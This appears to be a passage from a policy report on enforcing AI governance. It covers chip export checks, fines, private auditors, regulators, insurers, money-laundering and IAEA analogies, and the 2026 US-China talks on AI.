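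More money would help, but poor management also contributed to recent failures. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined visits that check whether buyers in mainland China and Hong Kong still have the goods and are using them as promised. Between 2020 and 2024, BIS selected 642 out of 9.3 million exports for such a visit, or about one in 14,600. This ratio exaggerates the gap, since most exports are harmless and BIS picks the riskiest. More seriously, 99 of the 642 checks were still open in BIS's records. Staff had never carried out 23 of them and had left half of the other 76 open for more than a year.

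In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, BIS staff had not added the Chinese companies to a watch list. Managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors, partly because the agency's software couldn't send reminders. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations and has begun to act on them. But the Chip Security Act would give the agency far more checks to follow up, so new agents would need a working case system as much as chips that report their location.

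Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The 2025 results support this. The enforcement branch had $87 million and brought in $192 million in penalties and more than $81 million in forfeited assets, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. But revenue is a poor measure of safety, because an agency that needs fines may prefer to pursue a rich American company that made a mistake over a smuggler whose money it can't reach.

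The maximum civil fine is about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction. David Peters, the head of export enforcement, considers this too low to deter violations. By a rough calculation, if a broker earns 30% on a smuggled shipment, a fine of twice its value removes the expected profit only if the broker has at least a 15% chance of paying it. A higher maximum would lower that threshold, but it wouldn't deter a shell company with no assets. Prison and the loss of future supplies probably deter large dealers more than fines do.

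### Private auditors

BIS could also use inspectors it does not employ. Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, proposes a system that would work as follows:

1. BIS accredits private, for-profit audit firms.
2. Anyone who imports certain chips must hire one of them.
3. The auditor looks for signs of diversion, through site visits and other methods.
4. BIS oversees the auditors and follows up on what they find.

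Competition might encourage auditors to develop cheaper methods, and the number of inspectors could grow with the number of chips without a vote in Congress. Avellar and Grunewald say that no system for accrediting these auditors exists yet, and they doubt that even $450 million would close the agency's resource gap.

Importers might choose the auditor least likely to find anything. In a study published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a remedy for this problem in pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. BIS could copy all three features.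 Without them, private auditors could approve warehouses full of dummies.

### Public enforcers for models and applications

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has technical staff and can threaten to exclude developers from a rich market. This makes it well placed to supervise large developers, including Chinese ones that want European customers, but it has much less power over an anonymous uploader with nothing to sell. National authorities oversee most AI applications, so they would be responsible for enforcing a ban on nudify apps. Many EU countries missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing these authorities, so enforcement may be uneven.

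In the United States, the FTC can act quickly against a company that lies about its safeguards, but it usually can't fine the company for a first offence unless the company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order. The Take It Down Act filled that gap for one type of harm. State attorneys general can bring cases when federal agencies are unwilling to, and California's attorney general enforces the state's law on frontier developers. State attorneys general are better suited to overseeing app stores and websites with local customers than to monitoring chips or training runs.

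The security institutes AISI and CAISI can measure how well a model hacks, but they can't order its developer to hold it back. Their test results would be more useful if another body had to act on them. The new American policy on synthetic DNA similarly pairs NIST's tests with research funders' power to withhold money.

### Courts, insurers and standards

Courts can order almost any company within their jurisdiction to change its behaviour, and plaintiffs can sue without waiting for an agency to act. But courts normally act after the harm, and absent defendants can delay a case, as happened in San Francisco's suit against nudify websites.

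Insurers could act earlier. A law could require a hosting platform or cloud provider to insure itself against damage it couldn't pay for from its own assets, and the insurer would then have a reason to inspect it. American boiler insurers began inspecting boilers in the 19th century. They had many explosions to learn from, but nobody has reliable figures for AI disasters. Insurers may prefer to avoid the risk altogether. Verisk, a company that writes standard insurance terms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurance also depends on liability, because a company that can't lose in court has little to insure.

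Standards bodies can turn a vague duty such as "adequate screening" into a list of requirements that an inspector can check. They work slowly and rely on experts from the industries concerned, so governments should set the level of safety and leave the standards bodies to work out how to test for it.

### Banks and money laundering

Proposals to check cloud providers' customers borrow from anti-money-laundering rules, which have for decades required banks to identify customers and report suspicious transactions. The record of those rules is discouraging, because compliance is expensive and authorities recover little criminal money. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services and so benefits from a large figure, estimated in 2023 that financial institutions spent $206 billion a year worldwide on preventing financial crime. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated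 in 2011 that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of such money, probably about 0.2%. Europol later found that EU countries permanently confiscated about 1.1% of criminal proceeds.

These percentages probably understate the benefit, because they leave out crimes the checks deterred and other offences that prosecutors prove with bank records. The total amount of criminal money is also largely a guess. Still, the figures show that most criminals can keep their money even when checks are universal and expensive.

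Part of the reason is that American financial institutions filed 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 financial year, far more than investigators could follow up. Banks risk a penalty for failing to file a report but rarely for filing an unnecessary one. They have also closed the accounts of charities and money-transfer firms because serving them wasn't worth the risk. This is another reason to limit cloud identity checks to customers who rent hundreds of advanced chips, since one agency could read all the resulting reports.

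The international side of the system has worked better. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989, writes standards that more than 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow. Its members review one another's performance and publish a "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses. The FATF can't fine anyone, but banks and investors treat listed countries as riskier. A 2021 working paper from the International Monetary Fund found that a listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

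A group for chips, similar to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), could review how well countries check data centres and list those that do it poorly. Its list could affect which countries get looser export rules, and that threat would be credible as long as countries need American chips. But as with the FATF, a country could pass every law the group recommends and still seldom enforce them.

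### What chips share with uranium

Gomes wants an international body that functions like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. The comparison fits chips much better than models.

| Feature | Nuclear material | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make more of it | A few countries, with large plants | A few companies, with large factories | Anyone who has a copy |
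| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, by weighing and sampling | Yes, by serial number | No |
| Does theft leave a gap? | Yes | Yes | No, the original remains |
| Signs of large-scale activity | Radiation and traces of material | Electricity use and heat | None from storing a copy |
| Ordinary users | Few | Many companies and universities | Anyone with a suitable computer |

Nuclear inspectors check that the stock at a site equals the opening stock plus arrivals minus departures. The same method works for chips. If a data centre starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000 and sends away 300, it should have 11,700. If inspectors count only 11,650, they know that 50 are missing. The method can't work for model weights, because someone with one copy can make a thousand more without any deliveries.

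The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so inspectors know how large a loss should alarm them. No fixed number of chips could serve as a similar threshold for long, because training methods keep improving.

The IAEA's record is mixed. Iraq hid a weapons programme from its inspectors before 1991, which led the agency to seek wider access to undeclared sites. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency can report a violation to the United Nations Security Council but cannot impose sanctions itself, and any of the council's five permanent members can veto a response.

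Those five are also the recognised nuclear powers, which do not have to open their weapons programmes to inspection. Inspectors under a treaty on frontier AI would have to start with the strongest countries, because they train the most powerful models. The arms control treaties under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites may therefore be a better guide than the IAEA.

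### What one country can impose

A country can regulate foreign companies that need something it controls. The United States can set conditions on advanced chips, the European Union on access to its market, and American research funders on the DNA they buy. None of these requires a treaty, and each has led some foreign companies to change their behaviour or given them a strong reason to.

This kind of power weakens when companies find another supplier. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips it could buy with a licence, because it was trying to build its own industry. Bessent thought China was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, the American controls still have time to work.

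Some measures need China's consent whatever happens to the chip market. No American agency can stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights, inspect a data centre in Shanghai or make a Chinese supplier with no American customers screen its DNA orders. The two governments could agree on these subjects without trusting each other on everything else. Both countries would suffer from an epidemic or from criminals with a powerful hacking model, so each government has a selfish reason to keep tools that could cause such harm from third parties. Limits on their own frontier training would be harder to agree on, because each would have to believe that the other was complying.

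Other countries would also have to build the means to enforce these duties. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with Chinese and European leaders, assessed 24 countries from public information. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses, or for overseeing data, supply chains and open-source models. The report calls for coordinated testing and verification, and would base each organisation's responsibilities on its actual control over a system, the information it has and its ability to respond.

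### Talks between the United States and China

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for alerting each other to incidents, but as of early December they had announced nothing that would bind a company. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working groups could keep problems from escalating.

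Bessent expected the United States and China to exchange methods for pre-release testing of advanced models before their next summit, in Shenzhen in November. But *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recounts that President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Shared test methods would be useful even without a treaty, since two governments can't agree on a limit for dangerous models if they measure danger differently.

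According to Bessent, Trump and President Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. The agreement covers how the two armed forces use their own systems, and would not stop a malicious actor from getting a model, a chip or a DNA order.

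In the week of the summit, the United States also tightened its limits on renting chips to Chinese companies. Bessent argued that competition would not affect the military agreement and that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Beijing may see less reason to open its data centres to a country that is trying to keep it behind. But looser chip controls are one of the few things Washington could offer in exchange for inspections. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but the announced agenda is mostly tariffs.
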